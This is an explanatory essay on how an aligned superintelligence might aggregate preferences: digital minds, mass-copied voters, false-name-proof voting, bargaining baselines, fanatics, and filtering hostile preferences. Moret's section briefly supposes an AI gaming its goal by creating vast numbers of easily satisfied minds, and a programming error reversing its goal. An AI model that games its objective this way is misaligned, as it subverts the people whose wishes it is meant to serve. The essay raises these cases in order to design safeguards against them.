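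Shulman and Bostrom consider the name "utility monster" potentially offensive and prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans, even if it has no more at stake. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives, but millions of lives are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass humans both in how good their lives are and in how many of them there are.

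Digital minds might need far fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Their pleasures might also last longer, because designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. Some minds might have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody press a certain red button once.

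A mind with superhumanly strong preferences is harder to define, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom accept that methods that give everyone an equal say would mostly prevent anyone from gaining influence through strength of preference alone. But they object that such methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and would ignore the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something. Weights based on bargaining power would avoid some of these problems, but would come close to "might makes right".

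The thermostat matters because simple minds would be cheap to make. Dr. Evil has a reason to build minds that feel strongly if stronger feelings bring more influence. But if every mind has an equal say, however little it feels, he can save money by building a trillion thermostats that all want what he wants.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom consider the common proposal to offset job losses from AI with a tax-funded basic income for everyone. If digital minds qualify and can multiply quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Allocating the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind running for a year.

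### Limits on copying and voting

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction by imagining that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Society would surely restrict this, if only because a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. It might issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to set aside enough money in advance to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates, so that Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would have one vote between them.

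In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form. They suggest that copies made illegally might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, so that nobody has a reason to make them. They also propose that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They reconcile these positions by pointing out that beings with equal status need not receive equal treatment in every respect. Limiting the political power of illegal copies seems a reasonable deterrent, but it disadvantages the copies because of a decision they didn't make.

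Sharing a vote also becomes less fair as copies grow apart. *Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, pairs the utility monster with a "fission-fusion monster" that can divide and merge at will. An excerpt in his post *New in Draft* describes Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself. One Shriya works in a laboratory while the other stays at home with a baby, and they soon become very different people. If they had to share one vote for life, each would have half the say of her neighbours. Vote sharing would also fail to cover a newly designed mind that resembled nobody but had its maker's politics. Requiring every created mind to share its maker's vote might cover that case, but applied consistently, the rule would also make human parents share their votes with their children.

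In Schwitzgebel's example of political abuse, a wealthy "Robo-Elon" makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. Making them wait eighteen years to vote seems excessive, because they are mature adults from the start. Schwitzgebel considers seven years instead, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, but he expects that this could still cause political chaos after a few elections. Robo-Elon could also create his duplicates the day before a census, or they could all apply for unemployment benefits.

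Another option is to let each AI person divide only once a year. The population could still double every year, growing roughly a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, the descendants of a single AI person would outnumber eight billion humans after 33 years. If new AI people had to wait seven years to vote, they would outvote the humans after 40. Schwitzgebel therefore considers imposing delays and costs like those of human reproduction, though AI people might find this needlessly restrictive.

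If an AI counts everyone only once, a seven-year wait is the same as a cut-off date seven years before the count. Dr. Evil had a week's notice, so he would miss the cut-off, but someone who had planned more than seven years ahead could meet it.

Shulman and Bostrom also see a use for mass-produced voters. They think a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest could satisfy nearly everyone, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% an enormous amount. The agreement would be hard to maintain once digital minds are in the majority. One approach they suggest is to create a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. This is Dr. Evil's method used for a better purpose, and they ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance. Part of their answer is that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so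 they may as well choose ones with good consequences.

### Voting when anyone can vote twice

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of Dr. Evil's trick, in which one person votes many times by opening many accounts online. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting more than one vote. Majority rule fails this test, because a second vote can break a tie.

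*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) works out which rules pass. It also requires that a rule treat all votes alike and all options alike, and that nobody do better by not voting. Every rule that meets these conditions works as follows. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If they disagree, the rule tosses a coin to choose between the two.

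Such rules leave much to chance. Suppose that 100 people all want a garden, with a playground as their second choice and a car park as their last. Even if the rule never ignores the votes, its draw leaves out the garden one time in three, and the playground wins. With *N* options, an option that everyone likes best wins only 2/*N* of the time. If one more person joins who ranks the three options in the opposite order, a coin toss decides every pair and the votes have no effect on the result.

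Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a way to improve on this when extra votes cost something, such as the effort of opening another account. Suppose there are two options, winning is worth 1 to each voter, and each extra vote costs *c*. As long as both options have some votes, the best rule gives the leading one a chance of

½ + *c* × (its lead in votes)

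up to a maximum of 1. One extra vote raises a voter's chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. If *c* is 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four votes is certain to win. Close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so in a large electorate the majority nearly always gets its way.

The improvement depends on voters acting alone. If the vote is tied at two votes each, the two supporters of one option can agree to cast an extra vote each. This raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favouring the first option, then in very large electorates the rule picks the minority's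 choice at least 40% of the time.

Dr. Evil's copies would be close to the worst case, because they would be extremely cheap to make and could easily form a group, since they all want the same thing. Even if they didn't form one, if each copy cost Dr. Evil a trillionth of what winning was worth to him, an option would need a lead of 500 billion votes to be sure of winning.

A superintelligence that can read minds could see that the copies came from Dr. Evil and treat them differently, much as websites can check who their users are to catch false names. Conitzer's theorem shows that a group can decide almost nothing if every vote must count the same, wherever it came from, and copying must never benefit the copier, so someone has to decide who gets a vote.

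### Who belongs on the list

Yudkowsky's list for CEV contains the humans who are alive when the AI starts. On the Arbital page, he gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, we might be wrong to think that they matter, and if we are right, our extrapolated selves will protect them anyway. Second, nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. He imagines animals outvoting humans in favour of a world where they are raised up as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Third, people who don't care about animals might reasonably object to a list that settles the question against them in advance.

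Yudkowsky recognizes that the first two reasons would equally justify the team building the AI in excluding everyone else on Earth. The team's own extrapolated wishes would include other people if that was right, and other people might turn out to want something horrible. His case therefore rests mainly on the third reason. Animals aren't supporting the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they can't get angry at being left out. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. He gives similar reasons against including every intelligent being in the universe, some of whom might have values as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

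A commenter on the page doubted that the answer stands out so clearly. Carol, who is rich, might want to weigh people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, might include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might include future generations. The commenter added that if the aim is to prevent a fight over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal votes would take much influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

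Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would include in CEV every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, from farm animals to digital minds. He asks what we would think of a CEV that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. After enough reflection, the men might decide to treat women's interests as equal to their own, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks relying on humans to protect animals is even riskier, given what humans do to animals on factory farms for the sake of taste. Digital minds would be at particular risk because they are easy to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering.

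Moret's comparison is a strong reply to the argument that our extrapolated selves will include animals if they should. He also answers the point about protest, since young children can't protest either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. Moret is less convincing when he argues that animals' strongest wish would be to avoid terrible suffering, so a predator's taste for violence would be outweighed by its victims' fear. That might rule out Yudkowsky's god-emperors, but it is little help with the many decisions in which nobody suffers terribly. Humans would be a small minority in those decisions too if every sentient creature had an equal vote.

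Moret sees that the AI could exploit an open list by creating new voters. If its goal were to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, it could create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and grant them all. So he has the AI consult only the beings who exist at the time of each decision. Any new minds join the list before the next decision. The beings already on the list know this, so he expects them to reject any plan that would give control to a crowd of minds who only want somebody to press a red button.

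This takes away the AI's own reason to create voters, but other participants may still have one. Suppose that 51% of the beings on the list get their way on some question. They could use that decision to create a trillion minds who agree with them, and they would never lose a vote again. They would know what they were doing, so foresight wouldn't stop them. The rule also wouldn't stop Dr. Evil, whose copies exist before the AI makes its first decision.

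Moret doesn't claim that his proposal is the best to try in practice. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to recognise their suffering. A programming error might reverse its goal, which would be worse the more beings it was supposed to care about. People who prefer the human-only version might also fight back and leave animals worse off than before.

Yudkowsky's list is much safer against Dr. Evil if it closes before anyone can make uploads, because he would then have one vote in eight billion, however many copies he made. But closing the list doesn't address minds created for the people on it to care about. The eight fanatics in the parliament had only eight votes, and none of the minds they wanted to torment could vote. On Moret's list, those minds would count as soon as they existed. They would outnumber everyone else, and the AI would have to stop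 hurting them at its next decision. The same rule would also admit any other minds someone created, including Dr. Evil's copies.

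## Changing where the negotiation starts

The fanatics' power in the parliament came from the lottery that everyone expected if the talks failed. Yudkowsky gave up the lottery but not the parliament, which leaves open what should happen when the delegates can't agree.

### How the fallback shapes the deal

Bargaining theorists call the result of failed talks the disagreement point. Nobody accepts a deal worse for them than this point, and someone who would lose little if the talks failed can hold out for more.

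With *d* for the disagreement point, the Nash solution for Ana and Ben is the deal *x* that makes this product of their gains largest:

[*u*(Ana, *x*) − *d*(Ana)] × [*u*(Ben, *x*) − *d*(Ben)]

If we add a constant to all of Ana's numbers, it cancels out in the subtraction. If we multiply them by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Nash solution therefore doesn't require people's numbers to share a zero or a unit.

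The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, is also unaffected by these rescalings. It is the best deal that gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point.

Suppose Ana and Ben can share a music studio for ten hours a week, and neither gets any time if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 1 to either of them, but Ana has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is 5 for Ana and 10 for Ben. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so Ana gets three hours and 20 minutes and Ben gets six hours and 40 minutes. Kalai also studied "proportional" solutions, which fix the ratio between the two gains and, unlike the other two solutions, need a common unit to measure them.

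### Moral theories that can't walk away

If a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that there may be no fact about what would happen if the moral theories in one person's head disagreed. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point leads to sensible advice. One candidate combines the worst available result for each theory, even if no single option is the worst for all of them. Another is the random-dictator lottery. A third is fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

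The method raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, then multiplies the results. This favours compromises. If each of two theories assigns 1 to its own top option, 0 to the other's top option and 0.7 to a third option, and the disagreement point is 0 for both, the third option wins whenever the person's confidence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

If we used each person's worst option as their disagreement point, Ana would again lose her park because of created minds, as she did under range normalisation. Once the AI could create a million suffering minds, her disagreement point would fall from 0 to −1,000,000, so her gain would be about a million whichever ordinary option won. The product would then depend almost entirely on Ben's gain, so he would get his car park.

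Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this danger in the case of Abdullah, who awards charitable grants. One applicant wants to search for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. Both of Abdullah's moral theories prefer another application, so this one shouldn't affect how he chooses among the rest. They suggest taking each theory's worst result only from options that no other option dominates. As with range normalisation, that would save Ana's park only if no participant wanted the minds to suffer.

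The disagreement point can also give an unlikely theory complete control. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that rates option A at 1 and option B at 0, and 1% confident in a theory with the reverse ratings. If disagreement is worth 0 on the unlikely theory and −*D* on the likely one, B wins outright once *D* is greater than 99, by a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. Yudkowsky's example of the 1% who want Hell for everyone else has the same break-even point, but here neither theory recommends harming anyone. B wins because the likely theory rates disagreement so much worse than the unlikely one does.

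In the draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By publication, they considered it an open question which was better.

### One sadist and three baselines

We can rerun Yudkowsky's example with other baselines, using the same ratings as before but making Sid the one hostile person among 100. The other 99 rate Heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and Hell at −100. Sid rates Heaven for them at 0, Hell for them at 1 and having the whole future to himself at 0.5. In a deal, Sid gets a share of the future to use harmlessly for himself, and the others enjoy the rest.

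The second baseline is that the AI does nothing, which we can count as 0 for the others. The third gives each person control of 1% of all resources. Similarly, *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes bargaining between agents who each represent one moral theory and receive part of a person's resources in proportion to that person's confidence in it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses donors who split their giving in the same way.

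| Baseline | Its value to the other 99 | Most they would concede | Sid's share (Nash) | Sid's share (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | −0.01 | everything | 3% | 51% |
| AI does nothing, and Sid doesn't mind others doing well | 0 | everything | 1% | 50% |
| AI does nothing, and Sid resents others doing well | 0 | everything | 21% | 60% |
| Equal shares, used freely | −0.01 | everything | 3% | 51% |
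| Equal shares, with no harm allowed | 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Sid does well under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because the number of people opposing him doesn't affect the result. The solution gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. The other 99 want the same thing, so their gains rise and fall together, and the result is the same as if Sid faced a single opponent. The Nash solution maximises the product of all 100 gains, so a larger opposing group pulls the outcome further from what Sid wants.

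If the AI does nothing when talks fail, how terrible Hell is no longer matters. Making Hell 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good would give Sid the whole future under the lottery, but his Nash share here would stay at 1%. The others would still concede everything to Sid if he could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. They would do the same for anyone else who could make one, however kind, because everyone now has a veto.

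A veto rewards resentment, because the more Sid minds other people's good fortune, the more of the future they must give him to get his agreement. In the third row, he rates a world where nobody gets anything at 0.1, since the others don't get Heaven. He then needs a fifth of the future to be as content as he would be if the AI did nothing, and the Nash solution gives him slightly more than that. If his rating were above 0.5, even the whole future wouldn't be enough.

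Sid could also ask for permission to hurt people instead of a harmless share. Suppose he wants nothing for himself, doesn't resent the others' good fortune, and would use his share to create minds whose suffering distresses the others. Suppose also that filling the whole future with such minds would be as bad for the others as Hell. Under the do-nothing baseline, they would tolerate this in up to 1/101 of the future, where the suffering would cancel out everything they had gained. The Nash solution gives Sid about a hundredth of that, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the future. In a future run by a superintelligence, that share could contain an enormous number of suffering minds.

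Equal shares remove the risk of losing everything in a draw, but if Sid may use his 1% as he likes, the others do no better on average than in the lottery. He can create suffering minds, a loss to the others of 0.01 × 100 = 1, while their own 99% is worth 0.99 to them. Their total is −0.01, as in the lottery, because a guaranteed 1% of the future is worth the same as a 1% chance of all of it when value is proportional to resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about James, who wants to divide a donation between two causes. Under the Nash solution, it would be equally good for him to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause, which they doubt most people would accept.

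If the others cared less about the created minds, Sid would have less leverage, but the minds might be worse off. Suppose a future full of suffering minds were only ten times as bad for the others as Heaven is good. They would then let Sid have at most 11% of the future to stop him. Sid values hurting minds with his 1% as much as spending 2% on himself, so he would accept any offer above 2%. But if such a future were only half as bad for the others as Heaven is good, they would never offer him more than 1.5%, so he would refuse and the minds would suffer.

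The proposal in the last row of the table avoids these problems by forbidding anyone to use their share to cause suffering. This rule protects people better than any of the baselines does, but someone has to impose it before the bargaining begins and decide what counts as suffering.

### When a bare majority decides

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the fanatics would lose their leverage. But the 51% in Cederborg's example, who barely care, could vote to have the other 49% hurt.

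The 49 have nothing to offer the 51 in return for being spared, because the majority can vote to take everything and hurt the minority as well. The disagreement point is already the majority's favourite outcome, so no deal could improve on it. If the minority did have a share of the future to offer, a small one would be enough. Suppose each member of the majority rates its favourite future at 1, or at 1.001 if the minority also suffers. An extra 0.2% of the future would then more than make up for forgoing the cruelty.

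Under the lottery, the same majority would expect about 0.51 from a breakdown if it got nothing from the minority's favourite future. It would then have good reason to share the future peacefully.

Cederborg's example depends on the 51 agreeing about everything. In most parliaments, people who vote together on one question disagree on the next, which gives a minority something to trade. But his parliament votes only once, so a single majority can settle everything.

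Requiring a larger majority reduces the number of people who can be outvoted, but it also lets a smaller group hold up the rest. If a decision needs two-thirds of 99 votes, 66 people can still do as they please to the other 33, and any 34 can block everything. If decisions must be unanimous, every participant has a veto, as under the do-nothing baseline.

### Leaving nobody worse off

In a reply to Cederborg, David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, suggested combining the lottery with a veto. The winner of the draw could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, meaning outcomes that are better for someone and worse for nobody. This would rule out hurting heretics, because they would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

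This works well against a Sid who doesn't resent other people's good fortune. If he won the draw, he could take the whole future and leave the others at 0, but he couldn't send them to Hell. The baseline would be worth 0.99 to them, so they would concede no more than 1%, however bad Hell was. The rule also protects created minds as long as someone cares about them. If the AI proposed to torment minds made in the likeness of Ana's daughter, Ana's objection alone would stop it, unless the proposal also gave her something she valued more.

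Cederborg accepts that this rules out hurting heretics, but objects that it probably rules out everything else too. He imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty determine the fate of the world, and no offer will change his mind. Punishing the heretics is worse for them than having no AI, so either choice leaves someone worse off. If two people like Bob had different ideas of heresy, and between them counted everyone as a heretic, they could block every outcome that improved anyone's life.

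Whether this leaves the AI any permitted action depends on the baseline for "worse". If the baseline is the same AI doing nothing, then doing nothing is always allowed, since it can't be worse than itself. Inaction is forbidden only if the baseline is a world where the AI never existed and someone objects to an AI that exists but leaves heretics alone. Dalrymple did choose a world without superintelligence as his baseline, and Cederborg's Bob does object to such an AI. It is less clear that Bob would object to an AI that switched itself off immediately, since it would hardly be determining the fate of the world. In practice the difference is small, because an AI that may only do nothing is safe but useless.

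It also depends on which preferences decide what "worse" means. Cederborg counts everything a person cares about, including what happens to strangers. If only Bob's health, comfort and freedom counted, his heretic neighbours' good lives wouldn't make him worse off, and many improvements would remain. That would in effect exclude his hostile preference, but it would also exclude Ana's concern for created minds, so she could no longer veto their torment.

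A commenter replied to Cederborg with an example in which nine heretics and a fanatic each have one cake, and a button can produce 20 more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets 11 more and each heretic gets one more, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and everyone is better off. The commenter admitted that this was unfair, but pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

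The example becomes less encouraging with more fanatics. Each fanatic must get at least one cake for every cake that goes to any heretic, so with *f* fanatics, the heretics can have at most 1/(*f* + 1) of the cakes between them. That is half with one fanatic, a ninth with eight, and almost nothing with eight million, which is one person in a thousand worldwide. Improvements can therefore exist but be nearly worthless. In reality, most fanatics would be far less annoyed by a stranger's cake than pleased by their own, so the heretics would do better than this.

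The commenter also argued that Bob can't have an infinite objection to an AI that spares heretics, because he would presumably accept an AI that did nothing if enough torture were offered in return. But Bob's objection only has to be strong enough that he prefers a world without the AI to everything on offer, like the version of Sid who gave "nobody gets anything" a rating above 0.5. Cederborg adds that Bob doesn't weigh the AI's good deeds against its failure to punish, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. He thinks this kind of judgement is common, as is the belief that it matters who ends up in charge.

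Bob might still change his mind after learning and reflecting, but every other fanatic would have to change too. The commenter put the chance that no improvements exist at about 20%, but warned that the estimate wasn't very stable. One suggestion was to build an AI that can't punish anyone and so has no duty to, or many human-level AIs that improve the world without determining its fate. Cederborg answers that Bob would blame the first AI for creating them. The commenter also expected the delegates, who would know everything and have unlimited time, to find some ingenious solution. But under the rule, the AI draws up the list of permitted outcomes before the delegates negotiate, so nobody is trying to keep the list from being empty. Cederborg points out that if clever delegates could add to the list, the fanatics' delegates could add punishments.

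If the list turned out to be empty, designers might be tempted to fill it by ignoring the most stubborn people. Cederborg warns that the people who are barely possible to bribe would then dominate the outcome. He imagines a list that counts only a fanatic, who thinks half of humanity are heretics, and an altruist, who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. If average lives would be worth 1 without the AI, the two could agree to give the faithful lives worth 10 and the heretics lives worth −7, which would raise the average to 1.5. If lives without the AI would be worth −5, they could agree on −19 for the heretics. The heretics could not veto either deal, because the list would not count them.

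### Deals that give threats no value

Some work on bargaining aims to remove the reward for threatening people, whatever the disagreement point. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains why some older solutions encourage threats. These solutions base what each side should get on a hypothetical fight in which each tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so a new way to hurt an opponent is as useful as a new way to help oneself.

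Suppose Sid and Ana are neighbours who can pay each other, and their utilities are measured in pounds. Sid can stay quiet, which is worth 3 to him and 10 to her, or hold a party, which is worth 5 to him and 4 to her. He could also burn down her shed, which is worth 0 to him and −100 to her. Under one of the older solutions, the shed burns if they can't agree. Staying quiet raises their total from −100 to 13, and they split the gain of 113 equally. Sid ends up with 56.5 and Ana with −43.5, so she pays him £53.50 to stay quiet.

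A later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), avoids this. In the simplest case, where only Sid has a choice, Ana assumes that without a deal he will do whatever is best for himself, which is the party. She therefore pays him just enough to make quiet equally good for him, and he ends up with 5 while she ends up with 8. Since burning the shed is worth nothing to Sid, it doesn't change how much she pays. With more players, the method averages over every order in which they might move. Giving everyone buttons that destroy other people's utility doesn't change the result, as long as the buttons work equally well whatever the other players do. Players can still gain by threatening to spoil only the outcomes that don't favour them.

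Suppose Sid enjoys arson, and burning the shed is worth 20 to him. His best option without a deal is to burn it, so Ana has to pay him £17 to stay quiet, which leaves her with −7. The ROSE value protects her from a man who threatens her for money, but it treats a sincere wish to hurt her like any other preference. It still improves on the lottery in one respect, because she would pay £17 whether the fire cost her £100 or £1 million. The price depends on how much Sid wants the fire, not on how much Ana dreads it. If an AI made the harm more horrifying to Ana by creating minds for her to care about, the price wouldn't rise unless this also made the harm more enjoyable for Sid.

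These calculations rely on money as a common scale. Without it, a two-person dispute may have several ROSE solutions, but each gives both people at least as much as they could expect from a coin toss whose winner picks their favourite outcome, provided the loser ends up no worse off than if the talks had failed. If Ana could walk away to a world without the AI, this toss would resemble Dalrymple's lottery. If she couldn't, a sincere sadist would be guaranteed at least what he could expect from the random-dictator baseline.

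Ray and Vohra (2024) keep Nash's product of gains, but they use what a group could secure by itself only to limit which deals are acceptable and don't subtract it from anyone's payoff. Suppose three friends have £12 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, but Ben and Carla could secure £6 between them without Ana. If that £6 were the disagreement point, Ben and Carla would start with £3 each and all three would share the remaining £6 equally, leaving Ana with £2. As a limit, the £6 has no effect, because an equal split already gives Ben and Carla £8 between them.

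We could apply this to the 1% example by treating Sid as a group of one. Suppose that the AI does nothing if the talks fail, and that Sid doesn't resent the others' good fortune but could use 1% of all resources to create suffering minds. He would refuse any deal worth less to him than that, so his Nash share would rise from 1% to 2%. It would stay at 2% however much the others dreaded what he might do. But if having the whole future to himself were worth only 0.1 to him instead of 0.5, he would need 10% of it to give up hurting anyone, and if it were worth less than 0.01, no share would be enough.

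## Leaving hostile preferences out of the count

Bargaining treats Sid's wish to hurt people as a preference like any other, so everyone else must either make concessions to stop him or put up with him. Designers could instead refuse to count the wish. Philosophers debated this idea long before anyone applied it to AI, because utilitarians face a similar problem with people who enjoy the misery of others.

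Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing the minority is there upsets them. If the AI, or a government, added up everyone's satisfaction, it might decide to remove the minority. The philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as fantastic, arguing that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews badly enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the desire needn't be strong if enough people share it. If each victim loses a million units of satisfaction and each persecutor gains one, the total gain exceeds the total loss once there are more than a million persecutors for every victim. An AI that could create minds could supply that many persecutors, if created minds count as participants.

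Giving hostile preferences less weight wouldn't solve the problem. If they had a thousandth of the normal weight, it would take a billion persecutors to outweigh each victim instead of a million. Chang therefore concludes that such preferences must be given no weight.

### Goodwill towards a sadist

Harsanyi, who defended comparisons of utility between people, would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people would still have them after reasoning carefully with full information. In his view, utilitarians satisfy other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards Sid can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana out of spite. Sid still belongs to the moral community, and all his preferences except the hostile ones, such as his wishes for food or company, count in full.

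The usual objection is that Sid's enjoyment is real, and utilitarians are supposed to count satisfaction whatever its source. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself and that we dislike sadism only because sadists in our world always do harm. One of Harsanyi's own arguments for utilitarianism strengthens this objection. He imagined people choosing between societies without knowing who they would be, with an equal chance of being anyone. A chooser might turn out to be Sid, and so would want Sid's pleasures to count. Chang answers that utilitarianism could rest instead on the ideal of an observer with equal concern for everyone, who would ignore preferences that deny such concern. This is a reasonable basis for excluding hostile preferences, but Sid needn't share the moral position behind it.

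Harsanyi's rule also affects the common scale. Suppose Sid rates a park at 0, a car park at 1 and the torment of his neighbours at 100. Under range normalisation, he has 0.01 at stake between the park and the car park. If the AI first removes his hostility, so that the torment is also worth 0 to him, his stake rises to 1. That gives him a hundred times as much say over parking, and perhaps far more than Ana, whose concern for created minds still stretches her range. The AI could keep his old scale, but then his hatefulness would leave him almost no say over anything. Rescaling after removing the hostility is closer to Harsanyi's idea that the rest of Sid remains a full member.

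Someone also has to decide which preferences are hostile. A pianist who wants to be the best in town wants every other pianist there to be worse than she is, but few people would call that preference hostile.

### Preferences about what others get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin avoided judging people's motives. He would count only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and exclude external preferences, which concern how these go to others. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his chance of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

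Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose Ben and Carla want the last place on a course equally badly, and Ana, who isn't applying, wants Ben to get it because she likes him. If Ana's preference counts, Carla loses two to one because she is less popular, although she has as much at stake as Ben. The economist Ng similarly argues that social decisions should count a person's concern for others, kind or malicious, only as far as it affects that person's own welfare.

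Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, objected that leaving out Ana's preference undercounts her. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not the argument itself. His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarians believe everyone's preferences count equally, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false and can't be neutral about satisfying a preference based on it. Chang doesn't think they would contradict themselves by counting that preference, since one can reject a belief and still care whether the believer is satisfied. But they would be in the awkward position of harming some people to satisfy a preference based on a theory they consider wrong. Chang also notes that Dworkin's argument would exclude preferences based on any rival theory of justice, including egalitarian ones.

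Dworkin's filter also removes kind preferences, such as the wish of an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more, and to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang would therefore count people's moral convictions about how they live their own lives, but not about how others live. Harsanyi originally kept altruistic preferences and excluded only antisocial ones, but later, Chang reports, agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

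The double-counting argument assumes that the person affected already counts once. Carla does, because her own wish for the place is part of the total. Pigs and created minds aren't participants in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so an AI that applied Dworkin's filter to CEV wouldn't count their suffering at all.

If Ana's concern for created minds no longer counted, the possibility of a million suffering minds couldn't widen her range, and she would get her park back. But the AI would also have no reason to avoid creating those minds if they were useful for trimming Ben's hedges. Making the minds participants would fix this, but people could then gain influence by creating more of them.

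### Laundering

The philosopher Robert Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering". Laundering filters inputs, so the wish for torture isn't counted at all. A right not to be tortured filters outputs, ruling out torture however many people want it. Goodin thinks rights alone are insufficient because a society that counts degrading wishes disrespects their targets, even if it never acts on those wishes. For range normalisation, though, an output filter has the advantage that it can take the suffering minds off the list of options that sets Ana's range, whereas ignoring Sid's wish leaves them on it.

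Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences, which would partly answer the question of who decides. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes, so ignoring the craving respects what he wants more deeply. People may also agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. Goodin argues that even a sadist who enjoys humiliating people has an implicit preference that society recognise their dignity. He wouldn't be satisfied with kicking a dog, because his enjoyment depends on his victims having a dignity that dogs lack.

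None of these reasons would persuade Cederborg's fanatics. They are glad to want heretics punished, they see tolerance of heresy as wrong, and they want heretics to suffer pain rather than humiliation. To exclude their preferences, Goodin has to fall back on Harsanyi's argument that a procedure based on sympathy can't require anyone to satisfy wishes opposed to sympathy. The fanatics reject that argument, so someone else would have to impose it on them.

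Goodin also observes that people often launder their own preferences when they decide things together. In Thai villages, researchers found that people's votes on public works often differed from what they had said beforehand, because they came to care more about the good of the community during the discussions. An AI that read people's preferences directly from their minds would bypass this public discussion. Unless it reproduced the effect of discussion when it extrapolated those preferences, it would count wishes that people would have been ashamed to defend at a meeting.

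### A veto for the people who built the AI

To guard against a cruel majority, Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital that the AI first work out everyone's CEV as if nobody would check the result. If anyone's extrapolated self worries about the check, the AI deletes that worry, so that people can't adjust their wishes to pass.

Next, the AI works out the CEV of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. The weight might depend on how much they did, how much they could reasonably expect to achieve, or how much they did as a fraction of what they could have done. Their CEV can approve or reject the result but can't amend it. The AI also removes from their CEV any thought that rejection might lead to something better, because the vote is meant only to establish whether the result is too horrible to allow.

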